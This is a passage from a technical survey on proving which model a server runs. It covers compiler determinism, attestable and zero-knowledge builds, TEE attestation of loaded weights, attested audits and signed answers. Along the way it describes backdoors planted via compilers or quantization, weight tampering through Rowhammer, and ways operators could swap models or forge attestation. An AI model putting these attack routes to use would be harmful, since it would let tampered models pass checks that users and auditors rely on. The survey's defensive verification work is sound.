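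*verify determinism with inductor benchmark script*, a change to PyTorch's own code, describes a test of torch.compile that compiles a model normally, then again with the compiler's timings deliberately distorted, and compares the results. The distortion changed the outputs of BERT and GoogLeNet, but the differences disappeared in deterministic mode. The tester could not produce any difference in DistilGPT2, a small language model. According to PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms*, the compiler in this mode uses the uncompiled model's kernel for operations such as matrix multiplication and attention instead of searching for a faster one, and it picks a configuration for sums by fixed rules. PyTorch warns that deterministic operations tend to be slower.

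drisspg (2025) ran a similar test on an attention function in torch.compile and had to correct earlier advice. Developers had believed that fixed array sizes and the default settings were enough to get the same results in every run. That was true when the function computed its output, but not when it computed the gradients used in training. With random choices forced on the tuner, two of the three gradients changed between runs. The attention kernel itself was the same each time. The variation came from a small sum that the compiler had placed in a separate kernel, and deterministic mode removed it.

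Both tests show that timing noise can change a model's outputs, but because they forced the choices, they don't measure how often this happens in normal use. They also compared outputs rather than compiled files, so they don't show whether the files would match.

OpenXLA, the project that maintains XLA, confirms that compiling the same graph twice can produce different programs, for the same reason as in TensorRT. It offers settings that fix the tuning choices and warns that turning tuning off makes programs slower, but it doesn't measure by how much. OpenXLA also explains that an unchanged program can give slightly different results from run to run, because some GPU operations let thousands of threads add to the same memory location in whatever order they finish.

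For TVM, there is advice but no experiment. In *Repeatable build/compile*, a discussion on the project's forum, a user asks whether separate tuning runs can generate different code for the same model. The answer is that they can, and that anyone who needs to recompile should keep the log from the first run.

### Saved choices as a build input

Most of these compilers can reuse the results of an earlier search, which keeps the faster kernels and makes the choice repeatable. NVIDIA's *Optimizing TensorRT Performance* describes a timing cache that stores how long each kernel took, so that later builds use the same kernels. The cache covers only the most common layer types. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* describes an editable cache that lets the developer assign a particular kernel to a layer.

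An autotuning cache must match the GPU, the compiler version and the settings. TensorRT rejects a mismatched cache unless the developer overrides the check. XLA relies more on its users, who have to clear out old entries and keep the caches of different compiler versions apart, according to OpenXLA's *Persisted autotuning (GPU only)*. XLA can be set to stop with an error when the cache lacks an entry, which suits a release pipeline. Otherwise, it measures the missing kernel again and could choose differently without anyone noticing.

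A cache also gives an attacker another file to alter. TensorRT's timing cache contains compiled code by default, and NVIDIA tells developers to treat it as an executable input and check its integrity and origin. If both builders load the same cache and it already contains malicious code, their files may both be corrupt and still match, so a matching rebuild is weaker evidence that the model is clean. NVIDIA provides a setting that leaves compiled code out of the cache, so the second builder can reuse the timings and compile the kernels independently.

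TensorRT-RTX, a separate edition of the compiler, does no tuning of this kind. PyTorch's *Engine Caching* explains that TensorRT-RTX compiles kernels when the model first runs and caches them on that machine. This removes timing noise, but the release pipeline then has no final machine code to compare.

### Checking the compiler with a second compiler

Two builders who use the same corrupt compiler will get the same corrupt file, as Thompson's argument about compilers implies. David Wheeler proposed diverse double-compiling as a reply. Suppose compiler A comes with source code, and its developers built the binary by having A compile that source. A tester who suspects the binary needs a second compiler, T:

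1. T compiles A's source. The result, B1, has different bytes from A because T generates different machine code, but it should behave as A's source specifies.
2. B1 compiles A's source again and produces B2.
3. The tester compares B2 with the suspect binary of A.

If A has not been tampered with, two programs that behave identically have compiled the same source, so A's binary and B2 should match byte for byte. If A contains Thompson's self-copying alteration, B2 will not contain it, and the two binaries will differ.

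The method assumes that T does not contain the same alteration, that compilation is deterministic, and that the tester has the exact source and settings. The source must also be clean, because a backdoor in it would end up in both builds. Hugenroth and colleagues add that the method does not explain how to obtain a compiler like T or a trustworthy machine to run the test on. They point to Bootstrappable Builds, a project that works out how to build modern systems from very little precompiled code.

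TVM and XLA don't compile themselves, so the method doesn't apply to them directly. A tester could instead build TVM from source with two unrelated C++ compilers, have each copy compile the same model with the same saved kernel choices, and compare the results. A difference would suggest that one of the C++ compilers had tampered with its copy of TVM, although the compilers might also just round a constant differently. Nobody seems to have tried this on a neural-network compiler. Like an ordinary rebuild, the test would miss *ImpNet*'s backdoor if the attacker had put it in TVM's source. Outsiders can't run the test on TensorRT because NVIDIA doesn't publish the source of its builder.

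### Attestable builds

Hugenroth and colleagues avoid the need for identical bytes. In an attestable build, the build runs once inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the hardware signs a statement of which source produced which file. A build goes through six steps:

1. A control program starts a new virtual machine in the TEE from a public image, and the hardware measures the image.
2. A small trusted program inside the machine, the enclave client, starts a sandbox, a restricted area for running untrusted code.
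3. The sandbox downloads the source and the build instructions and reports their digest to the enclave client. The client accepts this digest only once, before any of the project's own code runs.
4. The build runs in the sandbox and reports the digest of the finished file.
5. The enclave client asks the hardware to sign a document containing the image's measurements, the source digest and the file's digest.
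6. The developer publishes the document with the file, and a transparency log records it.

A user then compares the file's digest with the one in the document and checks the signature and the log entry, which takes almost no time. The sandbox is necessary because the hardware measures the machine only at startup. Without the sandbox, a malicious build script could change the source digest after it was recorded.

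The prototype runs on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, and has fewer than 5,000 lines of code. Hugenroth and colleagues used it to build 11 programs, including the Linux kernel, LLVM's Clang compiler, and five packages that Debian still cannot reproduce. Clang needed no changes to its source or build scripts. The developer only has to edit the pipeline's configuration to select the new build machine and add a step that collects the signed document.

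| Build | Ordinary server | In the TEE | In the TEE with a hardened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neovim, a text editor | 185 s | 167 s | 312 s |
| Clang | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
| All 11 programs | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 14 min |

Overall, builds took 14 percent longer with the standard sandbox and 62 percent longer with the hardened one, although the second figure is 68 percent in the paper's introduction. Starting the protected machine added another 42 seconds on average, which an operator could avoid by starting machines in advance. Neovim built faster on the protected machine than on the ordinary server, probably because the protected machine keeps all its files in memory.

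Hugenroth and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on security protocols. Tamarin found ways to replace the code, the finished file or the machine image undetected when users skipped the verification steps, but none when users followed them. The proof assumes that the TEE works as promised.

### Whom each method asks users to trust

With independent rebuilding, a user must trust at least one of the builders and that builder's machine. An attestable build instead requires the user to trust the hardware vendor, but not the cloud provider or the company that runs the build service. This is a significant change for closed-source software, which users can't rebuild themselves.

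The hardware can also fail, and researchers have broken the protection of several TEEs, including AMD's. Hugenroth and colleagues reply that the signed document includes the firmware version, so users can reject files built on firmware with a known flaw, and developers can rebuild them after the fix. An attacker also has to interfere while the build is running, whereas an attack that steals secrets may need only a brief opportunity. The reply is weaker for a flaw that only the attacker knows about, because users would not know which files to reject.

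A developer can combine the two methods by building a reproducible program in TEEs from three vendors and comparing the results. All three would have to be compromised before users received a bad file with matching digests, so only one vendor needs to be trustworthy, and users don't need to know which.

An attestable build can't detect a backdoor in the source or the compiler either. But the compiler is part of the prototype's measured image, so if someone later finds that the compiler was malicious, they can use the log to identify the files it produced.

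Attestable builds look well suited to compiled models because the hardware signs whichever file results, and the kernel choices may vary from build to build. But Hugenroth and colleagues did not compile a neural network, and their prototype would make it difficult. It runs in Nitro Enclaves, which have no direct access to other devices, so TensorRT could not time kernels on a GPU. The largest protected machine in the experiments had 64 GiB of memory, less than half the 140 GB of weights in the 70-billion-parameter example. A compiler that needed only the graph and a saved set of kernel choices might work within these limits.

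### Compilation with a mathematical proof

A zero-knowledge virtual machine runs a program and produces a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, which removes the need to trust a hardware vendor. To make the proof, the machine translates every instruction and memory access into polynomial equations. In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, Ron and Monperrus (2026) ran a compiler inside such a machine. The prover and the verifier first agree on the compiler's digest. The prover then compiles the source and produces a proof that this compiler generated this output from this source. Changing any of the three makes verification fail, as the researchers confirmed with simulated attacks.

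They used ChibiCC, a teaching compiler of about 10,000 lines, on 200 randomly generated programs, 31 source files from OpenSSL and 21 from libsodium, another cryptography library. All 252 compiled successfully. These are the median figures:

| | Random programs | OpenSSL files | libsodium files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source size | 2.37 KB | 1.85 KB | 1.21 KB |
| Ordinary compilation | 0.0092 s | 0.0021 s | 0.0023 s |
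| Compilation with proof | 78.91 s | 80.55 s | 82.28 s |
| Verification | 49.88 s | 48.64 s | 48.81 s |
| Size of proof and output | 2.79 MB | 0.52 MB | 0.52 MB |

For the random programs, compiling with a proof took more than 8,000 times as long as compiling without one, and the slowest case took over 16 minutes. Verifying a typical random program took 50 seconds, about 5,000 times as long as compiling it again. These measurements don't yet support Ron and Monperrus's argument that, once the prover has generated the proof, many users can verify the result with little computation. For now, the method's advantage is that the verifier doesn't need to recreate the build environment.

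Neural-network compilers are far larger than ChibiCC. If one normally ran in ten minutes and proving the run slowed it by the same factor as the random programs, a single proof would take about 60 days. The prototype also simulates a 32-bit processor, which can address at most 4 GB of memory, and it has no GPU for timing kernels. It outputs assembly code, which must still be assembled and linked outside the proof. The proof will still be valid if both sides agree on a compiler that is already corrupt.

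### Repeating the training run

The weights are the hardest part of a release to reproduce. A training run makes a vast number of small additions, and each update to the weights affects all later ones. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) isolates the effect of addition order in a small network where the order varied in only one operation. The researchers trained 1,000 models the same way on GPUs. The models all reached similar error levels, but the researchers describe them as "completely non-reproducible", even for one person on one machine.

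Kernel tuning has the same effect. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that tuning can lead to different weights even when someone recomputes a training run from the same starting weights with the same data in the same order. An auditor who recomputes part of a run from its log therefore has to accept weights that match within a tolerance, unless the developer fixed the kernels in advance.

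With enough control, some training runs can be repeated exactly. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* distinguishes fixing the random seeds, which adds little overhead, from making every bit repeatable, which also requires turning off tuning and avoiding any operation whose order varies. The drawbacks AMD lists include slower matrix multiplication, slower communication between processors and the loss of torch.compile's speedups, but it gives no figures. The second run generally needs the same number of GPUs, the same division of the model among them and the same library versions. Even then, NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* does not guarantee identical results for every model, because some operations have no deterministic kernel.

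Recent results are mixed. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two training runs with the same configuration still produce "meaningfully different models", and a retrained model can fail on individual examples it used to get right. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, is even harder to reproduce because one program generates the answers and another does the training. If their rounding differs, the model learns from slightly different probabilities than those that produced the answers. Yet *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that a collaboration with slime, a reinforcement-learning project, has made such training fully reproducible. It concludes that exact reproducibility for large models is "a tractable engineering problem".

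That may be true for a developer who controls the hardware and the software. An outsider would also need the training data, an equivalent cluster and the money to repeat the whole run. For most released models, users have to rely on a signed provenance statement, in a format such as SLSA's, instead of a rebuild, and trust that whoever ran the training filled it in honestly. The later steps are easier to check independently, because a second builder can start from the signed weights and repeat only the export and compilation.

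## Protocols for proving what a running server has loaded

A user can verify every signature on a release, and rebuild the compiled files, without learning what the server has loaded. The operator may have substituted a smaller model, cheaper to run, or an attacker may have replaced a file after installation. Runtime attestation provides evidence about the server itself. Companies sell services that attest their serving software, and at least one also attests the weights. Most checks on weights and operations while the model runs are still proposals.

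### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects its programs and memory from the machine's operator, the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) explain in *Attestable Audits* that early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single process and had too little memory for most machine learning. Newer TEEs, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine and can work with graphics processors that have their own protected mode, such as NVIDIA's H100.

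The hardware also needs a place to keep measurements that later software can't rewrite. Intel's TDX has registers that software can add to but not reset, as zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* describes. To add a digest d, the processor hashes it together with the register's current value:

new value = H(old value ‖ d)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. If the bootloader has recorded the digest of a malicious kernel, the kernel can add more digests, but it can't bring the register to the value that a clean boot would have produced, because nobody knows how to find an input with a chosen digest. Three of the registers hold measurements from the boot process, and applications can add to a fourth while the machine runs. The processor also has a signing key that the manufacturer certifies and ordinary software can't read.

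### One exchange, from start-up to the first request

In RFC 9334, the attestation architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, a relying party is anyone who acts on a verifier's result. A model server can have two, both described in Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*: the model's owner, who wants assurance before releasing the decryption key, and a user, who wants it before sending private data.

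NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of a reference design for running secret models on another company's machines, sets out the owner's half of the exchange. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* documents the user's half for a commercial service. With a digest of the weights added, the combined exchange has eight steps:

1. The machine boots inside the TEE. Each layer measures the next one before starting it, from the firmware to the kernel.
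2. The measured system records the digest of the serving software, such as a container with vLLM, and its settings.
3. It also records the digest of the weights that it will accept.
4. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
5. The CPU signs a report that contains the measurements and the nonce. Each graphics processor signs a report on its own firmware and security mode.
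6. The verifier checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the measurements with the reference values.
7. If everything matches, a key service sends the machine the key to the encrypted weights, and the machine loads them.
8. The user's software checks the evidence too, then encrypts the request with a public key whose private half exists only inside the TEE.

The nonce prevents replay, in which the operator saves a report from a clean machine, installs different software and keeps presenting the old report. The GPU reports are necessary because the CPU could otherwise pass decrypted weights to a GPU whose protection is switched off. Birkholz and colleagues call a machine like this a composite device, in which a lead attester collects the evidence from all the others.

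The public key in step 8 prevents a relay attack, in which a dishonest operator runs one genuine TEE, shows its valid evidence to the user, and then sends the user's request to an ordinary machine. In Cohere's service, the protected virtual machine generates the key pair at start-up, and the CPU's signed report includes the public key, so no other machine can decrypt the request. Tinfoil, a company that serves models from TEEs, ends the user's encrypted web connection in a proxy inside the TEE.

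A measurement is useful only once someone has matched it to known software. Cohere publishes the expected values in signed releases, which are recorded in a public transparency log. It also says its image is open source and reproducibly built, so outsiders can rebuild it and confirm that the public source produces those values. Without a reproducible build, they would have to trust the publisher about which software the values represent. Policies may accept any of several approved kernels or a range of firmware versions instead of requiring an exact match. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body behind RFC 9334, is working on a common format for reference values called CoRIM, which is listed in its *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

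For AMD machines, Cohere's customers run the verifier on their own computers and rely on NVIDIA only to judge the GPU evidence. For Intel machines, Intel runs a service that checks the evidence and issues a token valid for a few minutes.

The key service releases keys only to machines that pass attestation. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* explains that a changed kernel, driver or inference server produces new measurements, which someone must approve before production machines receive keys again. A release pipeline would therefore have to register new reference values before rolling out an update. This check mainly protects the owner. A user learns only that the owner was willing to release a key, not which weights the owner had encrypted.

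NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists dangers that remain, including a malicious image from the model's provider, vulnerable serving code, an application that logs users' requests, a compromised administrator of the key service, and physical attacks. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* includes among the components of such a system the environment where developers build the TEE's software. An attacker there could corrupt the image before anyone computed its reference value.

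### Weights that arrive after the measurement

Designers can easily leave out step 3. Attestation normally records a machine's state at launch, but the server reads the weights from disk later (Tinfoil, 2026). Suppose two servers start the same vLLM container, configured to load whatever is in a certain folder. On one server, the folder contains the original 70-billion-parameter model, and on the other, a sabotaged copy. The container digest and all the boot measurements are the same on both servers. Cohere's documentation lists measurements of the firmware, kernel, serving workload, container policy and graphics processor, but not a digest of the weights.

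Tinfoil closes this gap with Modelwrap, an open-source tool that combines a digest tree with a verified file system. Modelwrap downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face, checks the files against the hub's checksums and packs them into a read-only disk image. It then builds a tree of digests over the image, much like the one in a transparency log, but with blocks of 4 KB. Each digest takes 32 bytes, so one block has room for 128 of them and each layer is about 128 times smaller than the one before. For 140 GB of weights, the tree would have these layers:

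| Layer | Blocks of 4 KB |
|---|---|
| Weights | 34,179,688 |
| Digests of the weight blocks | 267,029 |
| Digests of the layer above | 2,087 |
| Digests of the layer above | 17 |
| Digests of the layer above | 1 |

The root is the digest of the last block. The four digest layers take up about 1.1 GB, which agrees with Tinfoil's measurement that the tree adds 0.8 percent to the image.

According to Tinfoil's *attestation architecture*, the root of the weights' hash tree gointo a configuration file, and the digest of that file goes into the kernel's command line, which the hardware measures at boot. When vLLM reads the weights, a Linux function called dm-verity hashes each block and follows the tree up to the root. If a single bit is wrong, the read fails. The hardware therefore measures only the root and the kernel, and the kernel checks the weights. vLLM needs no modification. Android phones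 have protected their system files this way since 2013.

Anyone can run Modelwrap on a public model and compare the resulting root with the one in the attestation. With a secret model, users can check whether the root has changed, but they can't tell which model it belongs to unless someone with access to the weights confirms it.

Verifying a signature before loading gives weaker protection, because a malicious host could change the disk between the check and the read. The extra checking has a price, and Tinfoil found that loading from a fast disk took about 80 percent longer. There are other places to record the digest too, and they differ in which software has to work correctly:

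| Method | Where the weight digest appears | Software that must work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Put the weights in the measured disk image | In the digest of the whole image | The boot software that measures the image |
| Use a verified file system | In the measured boot settings | The kernel |
| Hash the weights on loading and add the digest to a register | In a register that applications can extend | The program that loads the weights |
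| Hash the weights on loading and put the digest in the signed report | In the report's field for application data | The program that loads the weights |

Boot measurements can also miss compiled code. A server that compiles its model when it first starts, as vLLM normally does, generates the machine code after those measurements are taken, and a shared compilation cache is another file that comes from elsewhere. A team could put a finished cache in the verified file system beside the weights, or the serving software could hash the compiled code and add the digest to a register. But compilers that choose kernels by timing may produce different code on each machine, so the verifier would have no single reference value to compare the digest with.

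### Evidence from loading and evidence from operation

Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer checks them, so it would miss bit flips like those Lin and colleagues caused with Rowhammer.

Requesting new evidence does not reveal changes made since the last measurement. Suppose a server boots at 9:00, an attacker changes a weight in memory at 11:00, and a user sends a nonce at noon. The server returns a report signed at noon, with measurements from 9:00. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in a report may be much older than its signature, and that the nonce shows only when the hardware signed them. Cohere's proxy sends a new nonce each time it fetches the encryption key, and every response from the service comes with an attestation certificate. Cohere writes that the result reflects "the environment's current state", but it can't reflect unmeasured changes in memory.

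Repeating the attestation does catch some other changes. If the operator restarts the machine with different software, the next report will contain different measurements. If the manufacturer finds a flaw in its firmware, the verifier can update its policy and reject machines that passed the day before. If the serving software adds a digest to a register whenever it switches models, the next report will include the switch. An operator who asks for evidence every ten minutes could still miss a change for up to ten minutes.

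To detect altered weights, a trusted program would have to read them back from GPU memory and hash them again. It could check a part at a time. Suppose it picks 1 percent of the blocks at random in each round and an attacker has changed one block. The chance of missing that block in 100 rounds is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Checking the blocks in order would find it within 100 rounds, unless the attacker restored the original value before the program reached it.

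The reference values are another obstacle because the bytes in memory may differ from those in the file. A server may swap the rows and columns of a matrix, round the weights or divide them among several processors. Someone would have to compute reference digests for each arrangement, or have measured software compute them immediately after a verified load. Neither Tinfoil nor Cohere describes such a recheck.

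When a full proof at compile time is infeasible, Childress and colleagues suggest monitoring only the critical gating operations. In the model that *ImpNet*'s corrupt compiler produced, the gating operation would be the switch that replaced the output when the detector found the trigger. A monitor could hash the switch's code and constants to confirm that nobody had altered them since release. It could also sign a record of which branch the model took for each request. The survey gives no design or measurements for such monitors.

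The hardest part may be choosing which operations to list. An attacker's switch won't be on the list if nobody knows about it, and its hash will match if it was already in the official release. In the DcL-BD attack, an ordinary activation function did the switching, so the list would have to include every activation function in the model. Some models also switch legitimately. Mixtral-8x7B, for instance, selects sub-networks in each of its 32 layers for every token, so a 1,000-token answer would involve 32,000 selections.

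A compiler may also fuse the switch with other operations, and the monitor would then have to hash the whole kernel. The monitor also needs protection from the program it observes, since RFC 9334 requires isolation between the environment that takes measurements and the one it measures. The approach would probably work best for a few known operations, such as the switch that turns on a safety filter.

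### An audit result tied to a model digest

Attestation can also connect a model to its test results. A company may not want to give an auditor its weights, and the auditor may not want to reveal the test questions, because the company could train the model on them. Schnabl and colleagues place both inside a TEE that neither side can read. Their design, Attestable Audits, has three protocols:

1. In the optional preparation, a TEE receives the encrypted model, compresses it and signs a statement with the digests of both versions.
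2. In the audit, a new TEE generates a key pair. The company and the auditor each check the TEE's evidence, then send the model and the tests encrypted with its public key. The tests run in a sandbox so that untrusted code can't interfere with the measurements. The TEE publishes the score and a signed statement in a transparency log.
3. When the model goes into service, another TEE fetches the statements from the log, hashes the model it receives, and stops if the digest is wrong. With each answer, the user gets a signed record that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

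Proving which model a running server has loaded would expose a company that passed an audit with one model and then served another. It would also prevent mistakes such as deploying the wrong version.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to four bits per weight, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarization and toxic language. They repeated the tests outside the enclave on three setups: the same number of processor cores, a machine of the same price, and a graphics processor running an uncompressed model.

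| | Enclave | Same cores | Same price | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (pieces of text) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave made little difference to the scores. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the variation among the first three columns to random sampling, and the graphics processor's better MMLU score to its higher precision and a different context size. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary is for an ordinary CPU.

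Much of the overhead arises because Nitro Enclaves can't use GPUs. Newer hardware doesn't have this limit. Tinfoil (2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight protected H200 GPUs, with tools attached for inspecting the model's internal state. The overhead was 33 to 38 percent.

The protocol has two weak points. Schnabl and colleagues write that the audit's attestation covers the score, but in their pseudocode the TEE signs only the digests of the model and the tests and publishes the score separately. Unless an implementation also signs the score, someone could replace it. The preparation protocol is also meant to let a company audit a compressed model and serve the full one. The signed statement proves that one came from the other, but not that they behave alike, and a backdoor could be active in only one of them. Auditing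 the exact version that users will receive avoids this problem.

Running the same audit on hardware from several vendors would let users choose which vendor to trust. But it would also give attackers more chances to steal the weights or the tests, since breaking a single TEE could be enough.

### Signed answers and the location of the key

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format for signed answers. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the IETF. Sharif submitted it individually on 31 March 2026, and this version expired on 2 October. It is a work in progress, not a standard, and it describes no implementation.

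The draft sets out a chain of signed records for the training data, the weights, any compression, the deployment and each answer. Every record contains the digest of the one before it. The compression record also gives the rounding error for each layer, so a verifier can reject a layer with unusually large errors. Sharif cites research in which attackers hid harmful behaviour that appeared only in the compressed model, with a success rate of 88.7 percent.

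For each answer, the server signs the model's name, the time, a unique number, and digests of the request, the output and the model's weights. The user's software fetches the provider's public key and checks the signature, which would reveal whether anyone had changed the answer on its way to the user.

Checking the record would not reveal whether the named model produced the answer, because the weight digest is only text that the serving software fills in. An operator could advertise a large model and secretly run a small one. The software could write the large model's digest into each record and sign it with the genuine key, and the answer would pass every check that the draft prescribes. Sharif lists such silent substitution among the threats that the framework addresses.

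The value of the signature therefore depends on where the key is. The draft recommends keeping signing keys in secure hardware, such as a hardware security module, which signs data without revealing its key. The module prevents theft of the key, but it will sign whatever the server submits. A TEE can offer more protection if the key is generated inside the same measured environment that loads the weights and runs the model, and if the hardware's report covers the public key. To sign false records, an operator would then have to change the measured software, which would change the measurement the verifier sees. The draft's deployment record has fields for a public key and a hardware report, but the draft doesn't require the report to cover the key.

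*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) does require this link in its design for a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. The TEE generates a new signing key for each session, and the attestation report certifies it. The signed record contains digests of the original proposal, the cleaned-up text, the complete model input and the output, along with the measurement of the model and the scoring criteria. A rejected applicant could have an auditor confirm that the agency applied its declared criteria to the unaltered proposal, but the record can't show that the score was fair. Bicakci also prefers that someone other than the agency keep the reference values, because the agency could otherwise decide what counts as the correct configuration. Like Sharif's framework, the design has no working system yet.

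### Settings that a weight digest leaves out

Even a correct digest of the original weights identifies only part of what produces an answer. Many servers add adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. A common method replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two much smaller matrices. If W is 8,192 × 8,192, B is 8,192 × 16 and A is 16 × 8,192, then B and A together contain 262,144 numbers, compared with about 67 million in W. Adding an adapter doesn't change the original weight files, so their digest stays the same.

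Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, describes other ways to change a model's answers without touching the weights. An operator can add hidden instructions (a system prompt), supply retrieved documents, alter values inside the network as it runs, or adjust the probability of each candidate word before the server picks one. The last method follows a simple formula:

P′(w) ∝ P(w) × exp(λ s(w))

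P(w) is the probability the model gives word w, s(w) is a score from the operator's rule, and λ sets the rule's strength. Suppose the model is about to recommend one of two brands and gives each a probability of 50 percent. If λ s(w) is 1.1 for one brand and 0 for the other, the rule multiplies the favoured brand's probability by about 3, and after rescaling the chances are 75 and 25 percent.

Camargo proves that a rule of this kind can reproduce any distribution over the words the model might already choose. Someone who sees only the answers therefore can't tell whether a bias comes from the weights or from the server. The paper is theoretical and presents no evidence that any major provider secretly steers answers this way.

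The prompt and the output limits can matter as much as the model. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a prompt that compares the two numbers, and a rule that the model may answer only "first" or "second". If the operator removed the rule and changed the prompt to ask for both numbers, the model would reveal both people's wealth, even though its weights were unchanged.

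Camargo's remedy is a manifest with a separate digest for each component, which the TEE would sign together with the weight digest. Some components are easier to pin down than others:

| Component | What a digest could cover | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Its weight file | The server may use different adapters for different customers |
| System prompt | The text or its template | The final text may include the date or details about the user |
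| Retrieved documents | The search index | The index may change every hour |
| Sampling settings | The defaults and the permitted range | Users can often choose their own settings for each request |
| Steering rules | The code and its parameters | The effect may depend on the user's history |
| Filters | The filter's code and weights | The filter may run on another machine |

A filter on another machine would need its own attestation because it has to read unencrypted prompts or responses. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* states that every component with that access must be inside the attested boundary.

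Parts of such a manifest already exist. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service whose public attestation policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. Tinfoil's configuration file identifies the container images as well as the weights, so it also covers any filter or sampling rule the operator builds into a container. It can't cover instructions that arrive with each request. The server would have to include those in a signed record of the answer.

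An operator can publish the digest of a system prompt without publishing the prompt, but if the prompt is short or predictable, anyone can hash likely versions until one matches. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this, and an auditor who receives both the number and the prompt can still check the digest.

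## Laboratory tests of the speed and security of attested hardware

Every protocol for attesting a model server assumes that a trusted execution environment (TEE) can run the model fast enough to be useful, and that nobody can make the hardware sign a false report. Benchmarks on recent graphics processors show that the slowdown can be small. But since September 2025, several teams have forged reports that pass verification, sometimes using less than $1,000 of equipment.

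### Speed on current graphics processors

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 processors and an Intel CPU that supports TDX. They ran each model from identical disks with protection on and off, so any difference should come from the protection. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company with an interest in reporting low overhead, but they also publish the settings that performed badly.

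| Model and serving software | GPUs | Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second, unprotected | Tokens per second, protected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, SGLang | 1 | 64 | 2,637 | 2,592 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, SGLang | 1 | 64 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, vLLM | 1 | 8 | 1,772 | 1,179 | 33.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), patched SGLang | 4 | 32 | 2,458 | 2,420 | 1.5% |
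| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 8 | 32 | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% |

Time to first token, the wait before an answer begins, rose from 1,421 to 1,454 milliseconds for Nemotron and from 259 to 409 for Qwen3-8B.

The large slowdowns come mainly from the serving software. SGLang, a program similar to vLLM, normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. With protection on, the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish, and in the Qwen3-8B test it was busy 57 percent of the time instead of 74 percent. Nemotron's design prevents this overlap even without protection, so protection slowed it only slightly.

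Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker thread and made a few smaller changes. With these patches, Qwen2.5-72B lost at most 0.6 percent of its throughput in a test with 1 to 32 simultaneous requests. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer lengths, the median loss was 1.2 percent and the worst was 6.5 percent. The main serving programs do not yet include the patches by default, so an operator who installs the ordinary release could lose a third of the machine's throughput. Pour Demain's test on H200s showed a similar overhead, though the cause may be different.

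### Where the time goes

Protection hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. The extra time comes from encrypting traffic between the CPU and the GPU, and between GPUs.

The CPU sends the GPU a command to start each kernel. On one B200, protection raised the time per command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In the vLLM test, every step produced one token for each of eight requests, so the speeds in the table correspond to these step times:

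8 tokens ÷ 1,772 tokens per second = 4.5 milliseconds

8 tokens ÷ 1,179 tokens per second = 6.8 milliseconds

Asad and Grunseid attribute the extra 2.3 milliseconds to about 185 commands per step, at roughly 12 microseconds each. A larger batch makes each step longer without adding commands, so they expect the extra time to fall from 50 percent of the step towards 15 percent.

A server can avoid most of these commands by recording the whole sequence of kernels and starting it with one command. In a synthetic test with 181 kernels per step, protection made a step take 2.41 times as long when the CPU started each kernel separately, and 1.04 times as long with a recorded sequence. Multiplying the number of commands by 12 microseconds gives only a rough estimate of the added time. For the test without recording, the estimate is 2.2 milliseconds per step, but the measured increase was 3.7 milliseconds.

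If a model is split across several GPUs, they also exchange partial results through encrypted links. Encryption reduced the speed of large transfers between B200s by 11 to 18 percent and made a small write take 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Processing a prompt sends a great deal of data over these links at once, whereas generating a token sends little. A long answer therefore spreads the cost of the prompt over more tokens. For MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and 32 simultaneous requests, the loss fell as the answers grew longer:

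| Length of answer in tokens | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| 256 | 14.4% |
| 512 | 10.1% |
| 1,024 | 7.0% |
| 2,048 | 1.1% |

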